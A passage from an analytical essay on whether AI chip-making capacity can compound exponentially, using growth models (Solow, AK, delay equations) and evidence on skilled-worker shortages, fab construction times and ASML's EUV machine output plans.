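The exponential case for chips is weakest where production depends on skilled workers. An optics workshop can use machines to equip another workshop, but people still have to staff it. The small number of mirror specialists at ZEISS suggests how few people a step in chip production can depend on.

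Companies also have to choose to reinvest. If parts plants and tool plants each put only half of their output into expansion, the common rate falls from 40% to √(0.25 × 0.16) = 20%. Growth is still exponential because the reinvested share is constant. Critics of Mahalanobis, including the economists S. Tsuru and A. K. Sen, objected that the model leaves out demand. Katano shows that each choice of λ requires people to save a particular share of any extra income, and the original model has no mechanism that makes them do so. A government can try to impose that saving through a plan, but ASML's suppliers decide for themselves how much to invest in expansion. In the model's terms, the caution that Patel describes is a choice of a low λ.

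### How a small industry can outgrow its suppliers

The industries grow at the common rate only once they are in the right proportions. Until then, an industry that is small compared with its suppliers can grow much faster than they do. Suppose the economy of parts plants and tool plants starts with 100 parts plants but only 10 tool plants.

| Year | Growth of tool plants | Growth of parts plants |
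|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500% | 3% |
| 2 | 86% | 19% |
| 3 | 55% | 29% |
| 4 | 46% | 35% |
| 5 | 42% | 38% |

In the first year, 100 parts plants equip 50 tool plants, a large increase on 10. The number of parts plants hardly grows, because there are few tool plants to equip new ones. As tool plants become more common, the same supply of parts increases their number by a smaller percentage, while parts plants get more tools and grow faster. Both growth rates approach 40%.

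Economists who studied how a planner should speed up growth found that creating such an imbalance often helps. In Weitzman's two-industry version, the planner first puts all new capital into whichever industry is too small and then expands both together. The turnpike theorem extends this to many industries. To have a lot of some product in the distant future, the planner should first move the economy to the mix of industries that grows fastest and switch to the desired product only near the end. In the simulations of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (2026), the output of machinery and metals doubles within months because the US currently makes little of either compared with what fast growth requires. Electricity output takes years to double because the industry is already large and needs a lot of capital to expand.

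*Part 2* also has a simpler model, in which a new industry receives a fixed amount of capital from the rest of the economy each year and reinvests everything it makes. If K is the industry's capital, s the yearly amount from outside and g its self-reproduction rate, then

growth rate of K = g + s/K

The term s/K is very large when the industry is small and shrinks towards zero as the industry grows. For example, suppose two industries each receive 10 units of capital a year from outside, and one can also reproduce itself at 10% a year while the other can't reproduce itself at all.

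| Size of the industry | Growth rate if g is 10% | Growth rate if g is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110% | 100% |
| 50 | 30% | 20% |
| 100 | 20% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 1% |

One industry grows exponentially and the other linearly, but both grow so fast at first that the difference hardly matters, and it becomes obvious only when they are large. Fast growth in a young industry, such as AI chipmaking, is therefore poor evidence that its growth can keep compounding.

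The early phase can still last a long time. Suppose an industry makes up 0.1% of the economy and grows by 20% a year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3%. The industry would take about 15 years to reach 1% of the economy and about 30 to reach 10%. Capital that isn't tied to one customer also helps. Weitzman criticises Feldman's model for exaggerating how rigid capital is, since a railway can carry building materials as easily as flour, and a power station can supply any factory.

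How long an industry can keep growing exponentially depends on which suppliers it needs. Steelworks and power companies sell only a small part of their output to toolmakers, so toolmakers could outgrow them for decades by buying a larger share. They can't do that with specialised suppliers. ASML already buys the EUV mirrors that ZEISS makes, so it can get more only if ZEISS expands.

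## The case that people and skills set the pace

On the third view, chip-making capacity can grow only as fast as the industry trains workers or makes its existing workers more productive. In the earlier example, every plant needed ten specialists and machines could do none of their work. Usually machines can do some of it, and the economist Robert Solow published the standard model of that situation in 1956.

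### What extra machines add when the workforce is fixed

In its most common form, Solow's model says that

Y = AKᵅL¹⁻ᵅ

where Y is yearly output, K is capital (here simply machines), L is the number of workers and A is the level of technology. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly output responds to capital. For a whole economy it is about a third. Doubling both machines and workers then doubles output, but doubling only the machines raises it by just 26%, because each machine has half as many people to run it.

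Suppose 100 workers with 100 machines make goods worth 100 machines a year. They put 20% of their output into new machines, and 5% of the machines wear out each year.

| Machines | Yearly output | New machines | Worn-out machines | Growth rate of machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 15% |
| 200 | 126 | 25 | 10 | 8% |
| 400 | 159 | 32 | 20 | 3% |
| 800 | 200 | 40 | 40 | 0% |

While the number of machines grows from 100 to 200, the net addition stays at about 15 a year, so growth looks linear for several years. At 800 machines, all investment goes to replacing worn-out ones and growth stops. If the workers invested 40% of their output, growth would still stop, but later, at about 2,260 machines, with output 41% higher than at 800. In the Feldman–Mahalanobis model, which leaves workers out, investing a higher share of output would raise the growth rate permanently.

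If machines never wore out, growth would slow but never stop. With A and L fixed, the yearly addition to capital is proportional to Kᵅ, which is the formula kxᵖ with p = α. Capital then grows as t^(1/(1 − α)), or t^1.5 when α is a third, which is neither linear nor exponential. Output rises with the cube root of the number of machines, so it grows as t^0.5, which is slower than linear. In the example, output would take about 22 years to double and another 90 to double again.

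A fab uses far more capital per worker than the average business. If its workers accounted for a quarter of its costs, α would be 0.75 and output could grow as t³. But most of the price of an EUV machine goes to paying people at ASML and its suppliers, so α must be lower for the whole supply chain than for a fab alone.

Solow's formula may also overstate how much machines can add to output. In the formula, output can rise without limit if each worker gets enough machines. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that machines replace workers no more easily than this formula implies. If machines replace workers less easily than that, a fixed workforce has a maximum output, however many machines it gets.

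### Better technology and more workers

Growth can continue if technology improves or the workforce expands. If A grows at a rate a and the number of workers at a rate n, then in the long run

growth rate of output = n + a/(1 − α)

Better technology adds more than its own growth rate to output growth, because the higher output also pays for more machines. With α at a third, 1% better technology and 3% more workers each year make output grow 4.5% a year. This growth is exponential, but its long-run rate doesn't depend on the share of output that companies reinvest. If technology stood still and the industry added the same number of workers every year, output would eventually grow linearly.

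*Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth from a semiconductor-industry perspective*, an entry in a forecasting essay contest, notes that the chip industry has used better hardware in its own operations for decades. The industry grew faster than the world economy, but its growth wasn't explosive, which in the essay means faster than exponential. In Solow's terms, better chips raised productivity (A), but people remained necessary. AI might replace labour much more effectively than earlier chips did, which could be an important difference, according to the essay. The history is a reason to doubt that better chips alone would make growth accelerate, but it doesn't support linear growth either.

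### When machines can do all the work

If α is exactly 1, labour drops out of the formula and output is simply AK. Economists call this the AK model. With s for the share of output invested and δ for the share of machines that wear out,

growth rate of K = sA − δ

Here A is the number of machines one machine can build in a year. With the numbers from the example, capital grows by 20% − 5% = 15% every year, forever.

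Critics call this result a knife edge because it requires α to be exactly 1. If α is even slightly lower, returns diminish and growth eventually ends, while if it is slightly higher, output reaches infinity at a finite date. Nobody can measure α precisely enough to tell these cases apart, so the argument looks fragile. The table shows how much the difference matters, again with 20% invested and 5% wearing out.

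| α | Growth rate at the start | After tenfold growth | After hundredfold | After thousandfold | Growth stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 15% | – | – | – | 8 times the start |
| 0.75 | 15% | 6% | 1% | – | 256 times |
| 0.95 | 15% | 13% | 11% | 9% | about a trillion times |
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | never |

At 0.95, the machines would multiply a thousandfold in about 60 years, and growth would still be 9% a year. Over any period that a chip forecast covers, 0.95 gives almost the same result as 1, though the critics are right about the very distant future. A value of a third or 0.75 gives a very different result, so the answer depends on how much of the work machines can do.

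Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argue that if AI systems could do everything a worker does, companies could add labor by building more of them, just as they build more machines. Investment would then increase both capital (K) and labor (L). Their exponents, α and 1 − α, add up to 1 whatever α is, so there is no need to assume a special value. The argument requires only von Neumann's assumption that doubling the inputs doubles the output.

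Land and minerals would still be scarce, but Trammell and Korinek put natural resources at less than 5% of the economy, which leaves an exponent α of about 0.95. They also show that growth doesn't change abruptly as α nears 1 if technology keeps improving. In the long-run formula with a fixed workforce, technology that improves by 1% a year gives annual growth of 1.5% when α is a third, 10% when it is 0.9 and 20% when it is 0.95.

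Research could make up for a lower exponent. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that doubling research resources in the US economy eventually multiplies the level of technology by 2^0.32. If the exponent on machines is 0.68, doubling them multiplies output by 2^0.68 directly and by another 2^0.32 through better technology, so output doubles. With any higher exponent, growth is faster than exponential. But the 0.32 comes from an economy in which people did the research, and it might not hold if automated research expanded a thousandfold.

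The replies depend on machines doing nearly all the work, though not necessarily in every industry. Until they do, the supply of people matters. Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which machines replace people only in making capital goods, and capital still compounds. For chips, automation would matter most at the toolmakers and their suppliers. A shortage of workers also encourages companies to automate because it raises wages, which may eventually exceed the price of a robot that can do the same job. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at only about even.

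### How high a ceiling people impose

Negele and colleagues attribute the limit on AI chip production to a shortage of skilled people. They conclude that manufacturing capacity alone is unlikely to bring cumulative computing capacity above 10³⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations) by 2034. They think this makes some near-term scenarios for transformative AI less likely but still leaves room for a significant expansion.

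The ceiling of 10³⁶ operations is far above what current growth would reach by 2034. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could perform about 6 × 10²⁹ a year if they all ran non-stop at full speed. Emberson estimates that installed computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continued, the total for 2026 to 2034 would be a few times 10³⁴ operations, or a few per cent of the ceiling. Computing power would have to grow about fivefold every year for the total to reach 10³⁶.

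*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) suggests that power supply could expand enough for 10²³ to 10²⁴ operations a second if AI were lucrative enough. Even at 10²⁴ a second, chips would take about 30,000 years to perform 10³⁶ operations. A shortage of people may well limit the industry long before it reaches that total, but a ceiling of 10³⁶ operations is too high to help decide between linear and exponential growth.

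### Which workers are scarce

Workforce forecasts are more informative about the next few years, and the most detailed ones are for the United States. Quinn reports in *McKinsey Study Puts New Numbers on U.S. Chip Workforce Challenge* that the consultancy McKinsey and two partners estimate the US chip industry will need 189,000 more workers between 2026 and 2030. Of these, 104,000 would be engineers, 73,000 technicians and 12,000 computer scientists. McKinsey and its partners expect a supply of only about 62,000.

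The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Chipping Away* (2023) put the existing workforce at about 345,000. Adding 189,000 workers would expand that workforce by about 9% a year, and adding 62,000 would expand it by a little over 3%. These rates are rough because the two studies may not count the same jobs. If the gap between them persisted, the long-run growth rate in Solow's model would be about six percentage points lower.

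But the forecasts mostly treat people's career choices as fixed. Only about 3% of US engineering graduates enter the chip industry, so if 6% did, the inflow would double with no increase in graduates. Typical pay is good, at $127,000 to $187,000 according to TechRadar's *'We just don't see that there's enough technical people in the pipeline'* (2026), but the Los Angeles Times' *Chip worker shortage puts U.S. semiconductor boom on the brink* (2026) reports that most engineering students prefer better-paid fields such as AI. Chipmakers could raise pay to attract more of them. A small industry can grow faster than the supply of graduates for years by hiring a larger share of them, just as AI chips have taken a larger share of wafers.

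Location explains part of the American shortage too. The United States is trying to build up leading-edge production, which is mostly in Taiwan, and Samsung and SK Hynix are temporarily bringing in workers from South Korea. These workers help American fabs but don't add to the world's supply of skilled people. Worldwide, the industry will need about a million more skilled workers by 2030, according to a SEMI projection in Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor industry faces critical talent crisis*.

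Europe's figures may matter more for chip-making capacity, because ASML and ZEISS are based there. Nearly 30% of the European chip workforce will retire by 2030, while the number of graduates in relevant fields grows by less than 1% a year, according to SEMI's *European Chips Skills Academy publishes 2025 Skills Strategy Report*. McKinsey's *How semiconductor companies can fill the expanding talent gap* finds that toolmakers have much the same trouble as chipmakers getting the people they need to grow.

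The supply of technicians is easier to expand than the supply of engineers and scientists. *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026) describes a ten-day course in Arizona that more than 900 people completed. Many of those who answered a survey were still looking for work because employers had slowed hiring. Industry and government participants at a roundtable worried more about a shortage of engineers and scientists with advanced degrees, who take years to train. About six in ten new US graduates at that level in relevant fields are international students, so immigration rules also affect the supply.

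A fab employs surprisingly few people. Samsung aims to make 50,000 wafers a month at its fab in Taylor, Texas, with about 3,500 jobs, according to Tom's Hardware's *US chip fabs face massive 157,000 worker shortfall* (2026). By Patel's figures, that output could supply the main processors for about 11 gigawatts of Rubin chips a year. The 3,500 jobs exclude the people who make the memory, the machines and the building itself. Still, if 3,500 people can run a fab of that size, finding enough staff seems a smaller problem than finding enough who already know how to do the work.

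### Experience takes time to pass on

Engineers new to the chip industry typically need one to two years of extra training, according to a government survey that Karsten and Koslosky cite. Some of what they learn can't be known in advance. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* explains that a pattern can work on test wafers and fail once the fab is running 1,000 wafers a day, and that sensors sometimes miss the signal that would reveal the cause. Staff at a new fab therefore have to discover some of its problems themselves, even if they have solved similar ones elsewhere.

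This slows expansion, but it doesn't by itself make growth linear, because experienced people can train others. Suppose every experienced engineer trains one newcomer over two years. The number of experienced engineers then doubles every two years, which is growth of about 41% a year. If only one in ten trains a newcomer, the number grows by about 5% a year. Growth is exponential in both cases, as long as there are enough recruits and the share of engineers who train them stays constant.

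Retirements and resignations work against this. If 5% of the experienced engineers left each year, the slower of these two workforces would hardly grow at all. Karsten and Koslosky describe the industry's long-standing practice of hiring in booms and laying people off in downturns, which has given it a reputation for instability and makes experienced workers hard to keep. Their departures also leave fewer people to train the next group.

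## Whether construction time turns compounding into linear growth

Fabs take years to build, just as engineers take years to train. These delays slow the compounding of chip-making capacity, but growth stays exponential unless something else limits the number of new fabs or the delays keep getting longer. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders rely partly on the idea that delays prevent compounding when they point out that companies must finish each tool before they can use it to make the next.

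### The equation for growth with a delay

Take an industry that reinvests everything it makes. Let K be the capital it has in use, r the amount of new capital that each unit makes in a year, and τ (tau) the construction lag, which is the time between committing resources to a factory or machine and its first useful output. Without a lag, the yearly change in K is rK, so the industry grows at the rate r. With a lag, the capital that comes into use today comes from the output of τ years ago, when the industry was smaller:

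yearly change in K at time t = r × K(t − τ)

Now suppose K grows exponentially at some rate g. It was then smaller τ years ago by a factor of e^(gτ), so the equation becomes gK = rK ÷ e^(gτ), or

g × e^(gτ) = r

The left side rises steadily from zero as g rises, so for any lag, exactly one positive growth rate solves the equation. The industry settles at that rate and doubles every 0.69 ÷ g years.

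| Construction lag | Doubling time if r = 0.2 | If r = 0.8 | If r = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 years | 0.9 years | 0.1 years |
| 1 year | 4.1 years | 1.4 years | 0.4 years |
| 2 years | 4.7 years | 1.8 years | 0.7 years |
| 4 years | 5.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |

(These figures assume that growth is continuous. With no lag and r at 0.8, the industry doubles in less than a year because new capital starts making more capital at once.)

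A lag slows growth by a larger factor when growth would otherwise be fast. A four-year lag makes the doubling time 1.6 times as long when r is 0.2, three times as long when r is 0.8, and more than twelve times as long when r is 8. A long lag also reduces the benefit of higher productivity. Raising r from 0.8 to 8 makes growth ten times as fast with no lag, but only 2.3 times as fast with a four-year lag. Starting from a four-year lag and an r of 0.8, cutting the lag to two years speeds up growth about as much as doubling r.

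The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott put a similar delay into a growth model in 1982. Factories in their model took four quarters to build, and they used the delay to help explain booms and recessions.

### The first years after a jump in orders

The argument from construction time is right about the near future. Suppose an industry has a capacity of 100 and nothing under construction. Starting in year 0, it orders new capacity each year equal to 30% of its existing capacity, and each order takes three years to build.

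| Years | Capacity | Yearly addition | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 100, 100, 100 | none | 0% |
| 3 to 5 | 130, 160, 190 | 30, 30, 30 | 30%, 23%, 19% |
| 6 to 8 | 229, 277, 334 | 39, 48, 57 | 21%, 21%, 21% |
| 9 to 11 | 403, 486, 586 | 69, 83, 100 | 21%, 21%, 21% |

Capacity stays flat for three years, grows linearly for the next three and then curves upwards. The first five years of data alone would show stagnation followed by linear growth, even though the industry was reinvesting in proportion to its size throughout. The construction lag lowers the industry's long-run growth rate from 30% to 21%.

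Real industries already have some capacity under construction when demand jumps, so their output still grows, but the growth depends on earlier orders. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, held in January 2026, chief executive C.C. Wei said that a new fab takes two to three years to build. TSMC planned to spend $52–56 billion in 2026, which Wei expected to add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027, with the main increase coming in 2028 and 2029. Until then, TSMC is getting more wafers out of its existing fabs and converting some 5-nanometre capacity to 3 nanometres.

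A forecast of roughly linear growth until 2028 is therefore compatible with either view. Orders for new capacity are more informative. TSMC spent $29.8 billion in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025, and it raised its 2026 budget to $60–64 billion in its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call*. Spending has so far risen by a larger percentage each year, but capacity on order has probably risen less, because a 2-nanometre fab costs substantially more per wafer than a 3-nanometre one.

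The amount of capacity under construction could also give early warning that growth is becoming linear. If new capacity takes three years to build, an industry growing by 20% a year must have 73% as much capacity under construction as in use, because 1.2³ is 1.73. At 50% a year, it needs 2.4 times as much under construction as in use. If growth is linear, this ratio keeps falling. Companies have to pay for these fabs before they know whether anyone will want the chips, so a higher ratio requires more faith in future demand.

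### How long fabs and machines take

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) covers about 635 new fabs built between 1990 and 2020. The average time from the start of construction to the start of production was 682 days, or just under two years. Japan was fastest at 584 days, followed by South Korea at 620 and Taiwan at 654. China took 701 days, the Americas 736 and Southeast Asia 781.

In the United States, average construction time rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. Taiwanese fabs of the 2010s took 642 days, about nine months less. These figures leave out permits and other preparation. Semiconductor Digest reports an industry estimate, including permits and design, of 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe, and compares it with a very large fab in Taiwan that was built in about 20 months. The gap suggests that a good part of the American delay comes from rules and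 inexperience rather than physical limits. But closing it would reduce the doubling time only modestly, from 5.3 to 4.5 years if r is 0.2 and the lag falls from 38 to 20 months.

According to SemiWiki, Wei says a finished fab takes another one to two years to reach full output, which matches Coleman's estimate for solving yield problems. The fab sells chips during this time, so the ramp-up slows growth less than an equal period of construction would. TSMC gives a total of five to seven years for a new generation of technology, but that includes developing the process as well as building and ramping up the capacity.

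Adding machines to an existing fab is faster than building a new one. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade takes about two years, while a new leading-edge fab takes four to five, including permits. Most of the upgrade time is spent waiting for lithography machines, which take 12 to 18 months to arrive.

### Time in the queue

Much of that wait may not be construction, since Coleman estimates that assembling and installing an EUV machine takes only seven to nine months. The rest of the time, suppliers may be making parts for the machine, or the order may be waiting behind other customers' orders.

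The difference matters because the wait for a machine depends on how many the company makes, as well as how long each one takes to make. If ASML had orders for 105 EUV machines and made 70 a year, a new customer would wait 18 months even if each machine took only a day to assemble. If ASML doubled its output, the same queue would take nine months to clear. Queues also lengthen when demand surges, and the long waits for chipmaking tools in late 2022 reflected high demand as much as slow manufacturing.

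The lag equation already includes the limit on yearly output in r, so adding queue time to τ would count that limit twice.

To shorten its queue, though, a toolmaker may first have to build another factory. If that factory takes two years to build, its first machine takes another year, and the fab takes two more, the first additional chips arrive after five years. But companies can start the next factory before those chips arrive, so growth doesn't have to proceed in five-year steps.

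The earlier example of parts plants and tool plants shows how several delays combine. If tool plants take τ₁ years to build and parts plants τ₂, the growth rate satisfies

g² × e^(g(τ₁ + τ₂)) = 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16

Taking the square root of both sides gives

g × e^(g × average lag) = 0.4

This is the single-industry equation with the average of the two lags in place of τ. Lags of one and five years together slow growth exactly as much as two lags of three years. In both cases the plants double in 3.3 years, compared with 1.7 years with no delay. One very slow step therefore slows growth less than its length suggests if the other steps are quick.

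### Why a three-year project can have a one-year lag

Even pure construction time overstates the lag, because builders don't use all the materials on the first day. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates the effective lag at about half the construction time. If builders commit resources evenly over six months, the first materials are idle for six months and the last for almost no time, so the average idle time is three months.

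For a fab the effect is larger. The building accounts for only 20–40% of the cost, according to VerWey, and most of the rest is machines, which arrive towards the end of construction. Suppose a fab takes three years to build, with 30% of the money spent evenly on the building over the first two years and 70% spent evenly on machines over the third. The average lag between spending and opening is then two years for the building and half a year for the machines, or about 11 months overall. If r is 0.8, capital doubles in about 1.5 years, compared with 2.2 years if all the money were spent three years before opening.

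This leaves out the time that toolmakers spend making the machines, so the true figure is higher. A customer who needs chips soon must still wait three years for the first ones. The average matters only for how fast an industry can compound once it has started many projects one after another.

*Part 1* also calculates what such lags would do to a fully automated US economy. Growth rates are continuous, as in the lag equation.

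| Effective lag for structures | Growth rate a year, no lag for equipment | Growth rate a year, six-month lag for equipment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| 6 months | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 1 year | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 2 years | 0.49 | 0.46 |

In the worst case here, the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 10 or 11 months. Structures make up about half the capital in the model, so a two-year lag for structures alone is an average lag of one year across all capital. With that lag, the model and the simple equation both give a doubling time of 1.4 years.

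*Part 1* argues that much shorter lags of three to six months are realistic for factories put up by robots working around the clock. It cites Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which took 168 days to build. A fab is harder to build than a car factory. Its machines are extremely sensitive to vibration, and Semiconductor Digest describes fabs with 2,000 machines that each need about 50 connections for power, gases and other supplies. The longer lags in the table are probably a better guide for chips. The model also uses one lag for all structures and another for all equipment, so it doesn't represent the slow ramp-up of a fab.

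### What would make the growth linear

Construction time produces linear growth if the number of projects under way can't increase. Suppose the world has ten crews that can build fabs, and each fab takes two and a half years. Together the crews finish four fabs a year. If they learned to build a fab in two years, they would finish five a year, so growth would be faster but still linear. It is linear because the number of crews is fixed. If that number grew, capacity could compound at either construction speed.

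Past fab construction suggests that the number of construction crews can grow. VerWey counts 14 new fabs in China in the 1990s, 75 in the 2000s and 95 in the 2010s. The average construction time there fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s, so building more fabs didn't slow down each one. Fabs that could process at least 100,000 wafers a month didn't take much longer than the average for all fabs either. They took between 655 and 731 days on average, depending on the region.

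This evidence shows that fab construction can expand, but not that the supply of the scarcest machines can, so it doesn't settle the matter for AI chips. Almost all of these fabs opened before chipmakers used EUV machines in volume, and their owners could buy equipment from a world market much larger than China's share of it.

Lags could also get longer as the industry grows, and that would be a more serious problem for compounding. Epoch AI's estimate that lead times rise by about a year with every tenfold increase in scale may seem to show this. But the estimate is a best guess about the computing power of a single AI company, and it comes from the different kinds of project that the company needs as it grows:

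| Value of the company's computing power | What it has to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting GPUs | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying GPUs | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | A data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major fab upgrade | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge fab | 4–5 years |

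The lead time rises mainly because the company moves from renting chips to paying for fabs. The chip industry as a whole is already building fabs, so its lead time has little room to rise further. The industry might also have to wait for toolmakers to build new factories, but building a hundred fabs instead of ten needn't make each one take longer.

Part of the slowdown Epoch AI expects also comes from investors, who would rather see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next. With longer waits between these decisions, a company like OpenAI would reach a trillion dollars' worth of computing power around 2035 instead of 2030. The size of the effect is uncertain. Elsewhere in the article, Epoch AI says a tenfold increase might add four months rather than eight, and notes that xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when such projects typically take one to two years.

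Even if the estimate applied to the whole industry, growth would be far from linear. Suppose the first tenfold increase took three years and each later one took a year longer than the one before. Annual growth would slow from 115% to 78%, 58% and then 47%, but after 18 years capacity would be 10,000 times its starting level. Linear growth that matched the first three years would have reached 55 times the starting level.

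## Whether the makers of lithography machines can expand in proportion to demand

ASML's output of EUV machines is now increasing, whereas the simplest linear case assumes it stays constant. ASML shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025 and expects to ship about 65 in 2026. It plans to raise capacity by about 30% in 2027 and is studying another 30% increase for 2028. Its existing buildings have room for all of this growth, but growth after 2028 will depend on new ones, so those years will be a better test of whether output can compound.

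### What ASML makes and plans to make

ASML calls its standard EUV machines low-NA. NA stands for numerical aperture, a measure of the angle over which the optics take in light. The company's newer High-NA machines take in light over a wider angle, which lets them print finer patterns. ASML also makes older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The most advanced of these are immersion machines, which print through a thin film of water.

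The table combines EUV figures from Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) with immersion figures from ASML (2026).

| Year | Low-NA EUV machines | Yearly addition | Growth rate | Immersion machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (shipped) | 44 | – | – | about 130 |
| 2026 (expected) | 65 | 21 | 48% | 130 |
| 2027 (planned) | 85 | 20 | 31% | 170 |
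| 2028 (under study) | 110 | 25 | 29% | 220 |

In the third quarter of 2026 ASML sold 17 EUV machines, a pace of 68 a year. It also expects to ship four or five High-NA machines in 2026, which would bring the year's total to about 70, the figure Patel uses.

The EUV column looks more linear than exponential, because the yearly additions barely change between 2026 and 2027 and the growth rate falls. But Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026) reports that ASML is considering perhaps a dozen more machines for 2028. With 122 machines instead of 110, the last addition would be 37 and the last growth rate 44%, and the column would no longer look linear. The column is therefore weak evidence either way, since a dozen machines could change its shape and two of the three growth rates rest on plans.

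Fab capacity depends on all the machines in use, not just the new ones. If fabs had 300 EUV machines at the start of 2026 and retire none, they will have 365 at the end of 2026, 450 at the end of 2027 and 560 at the end of 2028. That is annual growth of 22%, 23% and 24%, which is close to exponential. If ASML's output stayed at 65 machines a year, growth would slow from 22% to 18% and then 15%.

If ASML carries out its plans, the simplest linear case therefore won't hold for the next two years, but the linear case in which output rises by fixed steps still could. The next table continues from 560 machines in use at the end of 2028, under three assumptions about what ASML does afterwards.

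| ASML's yearly output after 2028 | Machines in use, end of 2030 | End of 2035 | Growth rate in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 110 | 780 | 1,330 | 9% |
| Rises by 22 machines a year | 850 | 1,950 | 16% |
| Rises by 30% a year | 890 | 3,070 | 29% |

The second and third paths still differ by only about 5% in 2030, but by 2035 the gap is very large. ASML's yearly output would distinguish them sooner, since it would be 154 machines in 2030 on the second path and 186 on the third.

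ASML has raised its plans at every update so far in 2026. In April, it planned at least 60 low-NA machines for 2026 and at least 80 for 2027. In July, it raised both figures and added the possible increase for 2028. In October, it concluded that even this wouldn't fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that some customers were already asking about machines for 2029 and 2030. Patel's March forecast of a little over 100 machines in 2030 now looks too low, because ASML may pass that number in 2028.

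### The target that ASML missed

In 2022, ASML planned to expand its capacity to 90 EUV and 600 DUV machines a year by 2025, according to *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030* from SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Patel is chief analyst. It shipped fewer than half that many low-NA EUV machines in 2025. It is also still far from the DUV target, having sold only 266 new lithography machines of all types in the first three quarters of 2026.

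Weak demand seems to explain most of the shortfall. Van Gerven (2026) writes in *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* that ASML could meet only about half of demand at the peak of the pandemic chip boom. ASML responded by preparing an expansion it could activate when needed, but then the boom ended. In late 2022, SemiAnalysis saw chipmakers using much less of their existing capacity and doubted anyone would want so many machines.

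In 2025, ASML still expected modest demand for some machines, as its finance chief, Roger Dassen, discussed on the July 2026 earnings call (transcript in Statementdog, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). ASML had told ZEISS, its main optics supplier, to prepare optics for far fewer immersion machines than customers turned out to want, so shipments were low in the first half of 2026. ASML wouldn't have asked for less if optics had been limiting its sales. Once orders rose, it also increased EUV shipments by almost half in a year without a new factory.

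Supply probably played some part too. If ASML had been ready to make 90 EUV machines a year in 2025, it could have made more than 65 in 2026, when customers wanted as many as they could get. It apparently had the buildings and some of the parts that take longest to obtain, but not everything that 90 machines require.

The missed target is a reason to doubt the plans for 2028, but customers have committed more firmly this time. By July, orders nearly covered ASML's planned low-NA output for 2027. ASML now asks for down payments that, in Dassen's words, are "enough to hurt" a customer who cancels.

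### Buildings, optics and people

ASML assembles its machines in cleanroom cabins, and it is freeing some of them by moving prototypes and research machines elsewhere. It is also trying to assemble each machine faster. Coleman estimates that assembly takes four or five months. Cutting it from five months to four would let 25 cabins produce 75 machines a year instead of 60, an increase of 25%.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in July that these measures are enough for both 30% increases, without new cleanrooms. But ASML can't repeat them indefinitely. It can move a prototype out of a cabin only once, and each further cut in assembly time will probably be harder than the last.

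New buildings take longer. ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September 2026, and Khaleej Times reports that the first phase should open in 2029. Dassen said in October that the company is looking for places to build around the world, but that new capacity will realistically arrive from 2029, according to ANP's *ASML wil bottleneck in chipketen voorkomen* (2026). To keep growing by 30% a year after 2028, ASML would need to make about 143 low-NA machines in 2029 and 186 in 2030. Unless it can make still more machines in its old buildings, the new ones would need room for about 75 a year within two years of opening.

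Patel expects suppliers to be the harder problem, especially ZEISS, which has few mirror specialists. But Fouquet told investors in October that ASML's suppliers, including ZEISS, weren't the limiting factor. Dassen's explanation is that ASML and its suppliers had already invested heavily in the parts that take longest to make, so they now have to get the most out of the capacity they have.

Fouquet knows more about ZEISS's output than an outside analyst does, but he also had a reason to reassure investors. He and Patel may not disagree much, since Fouquet was discussing ASML's current limits and Patel is worried about the rest of the decade. Once ASML's suppliers are using all the capacity they gained from earlier investments, they will need new workshops and more specialists, just as ASML needs new buildings. If ZEISS starts expanding only after ASML's new campus opens, ASML could have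 empty cabins because it lacks mirrors for more machines.

The light source, another part that could hold up production, is improving. ASML has demonstrated a 1,000-watt source, which will make future machines faster. The company also needs people to install machines at customers' fabs, and it is enlarging those teams.

Money doesn't seem to be a serious limit. ASML spent about €1.1 billion buying back shares in each of the first two quarters of 2026. It could have spent that money on expansion if it had thought this would help. ASML also has room to raise prices. *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the company was planning price increases despite resistance from TSMC, its largest customer. Higher prices would make expansion more profitable for ASML and could help it pay suppliers to expand too.

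ASML also doesn't wait for firm orders before it expands. In July it was preparing to make 110 machines in 2028, although it didn't yet have orders for that many. It isn't yet accepting orders for 2029 and 2030, because Dassen doesn't want to sell out to the first few customers and have nothing left for others.

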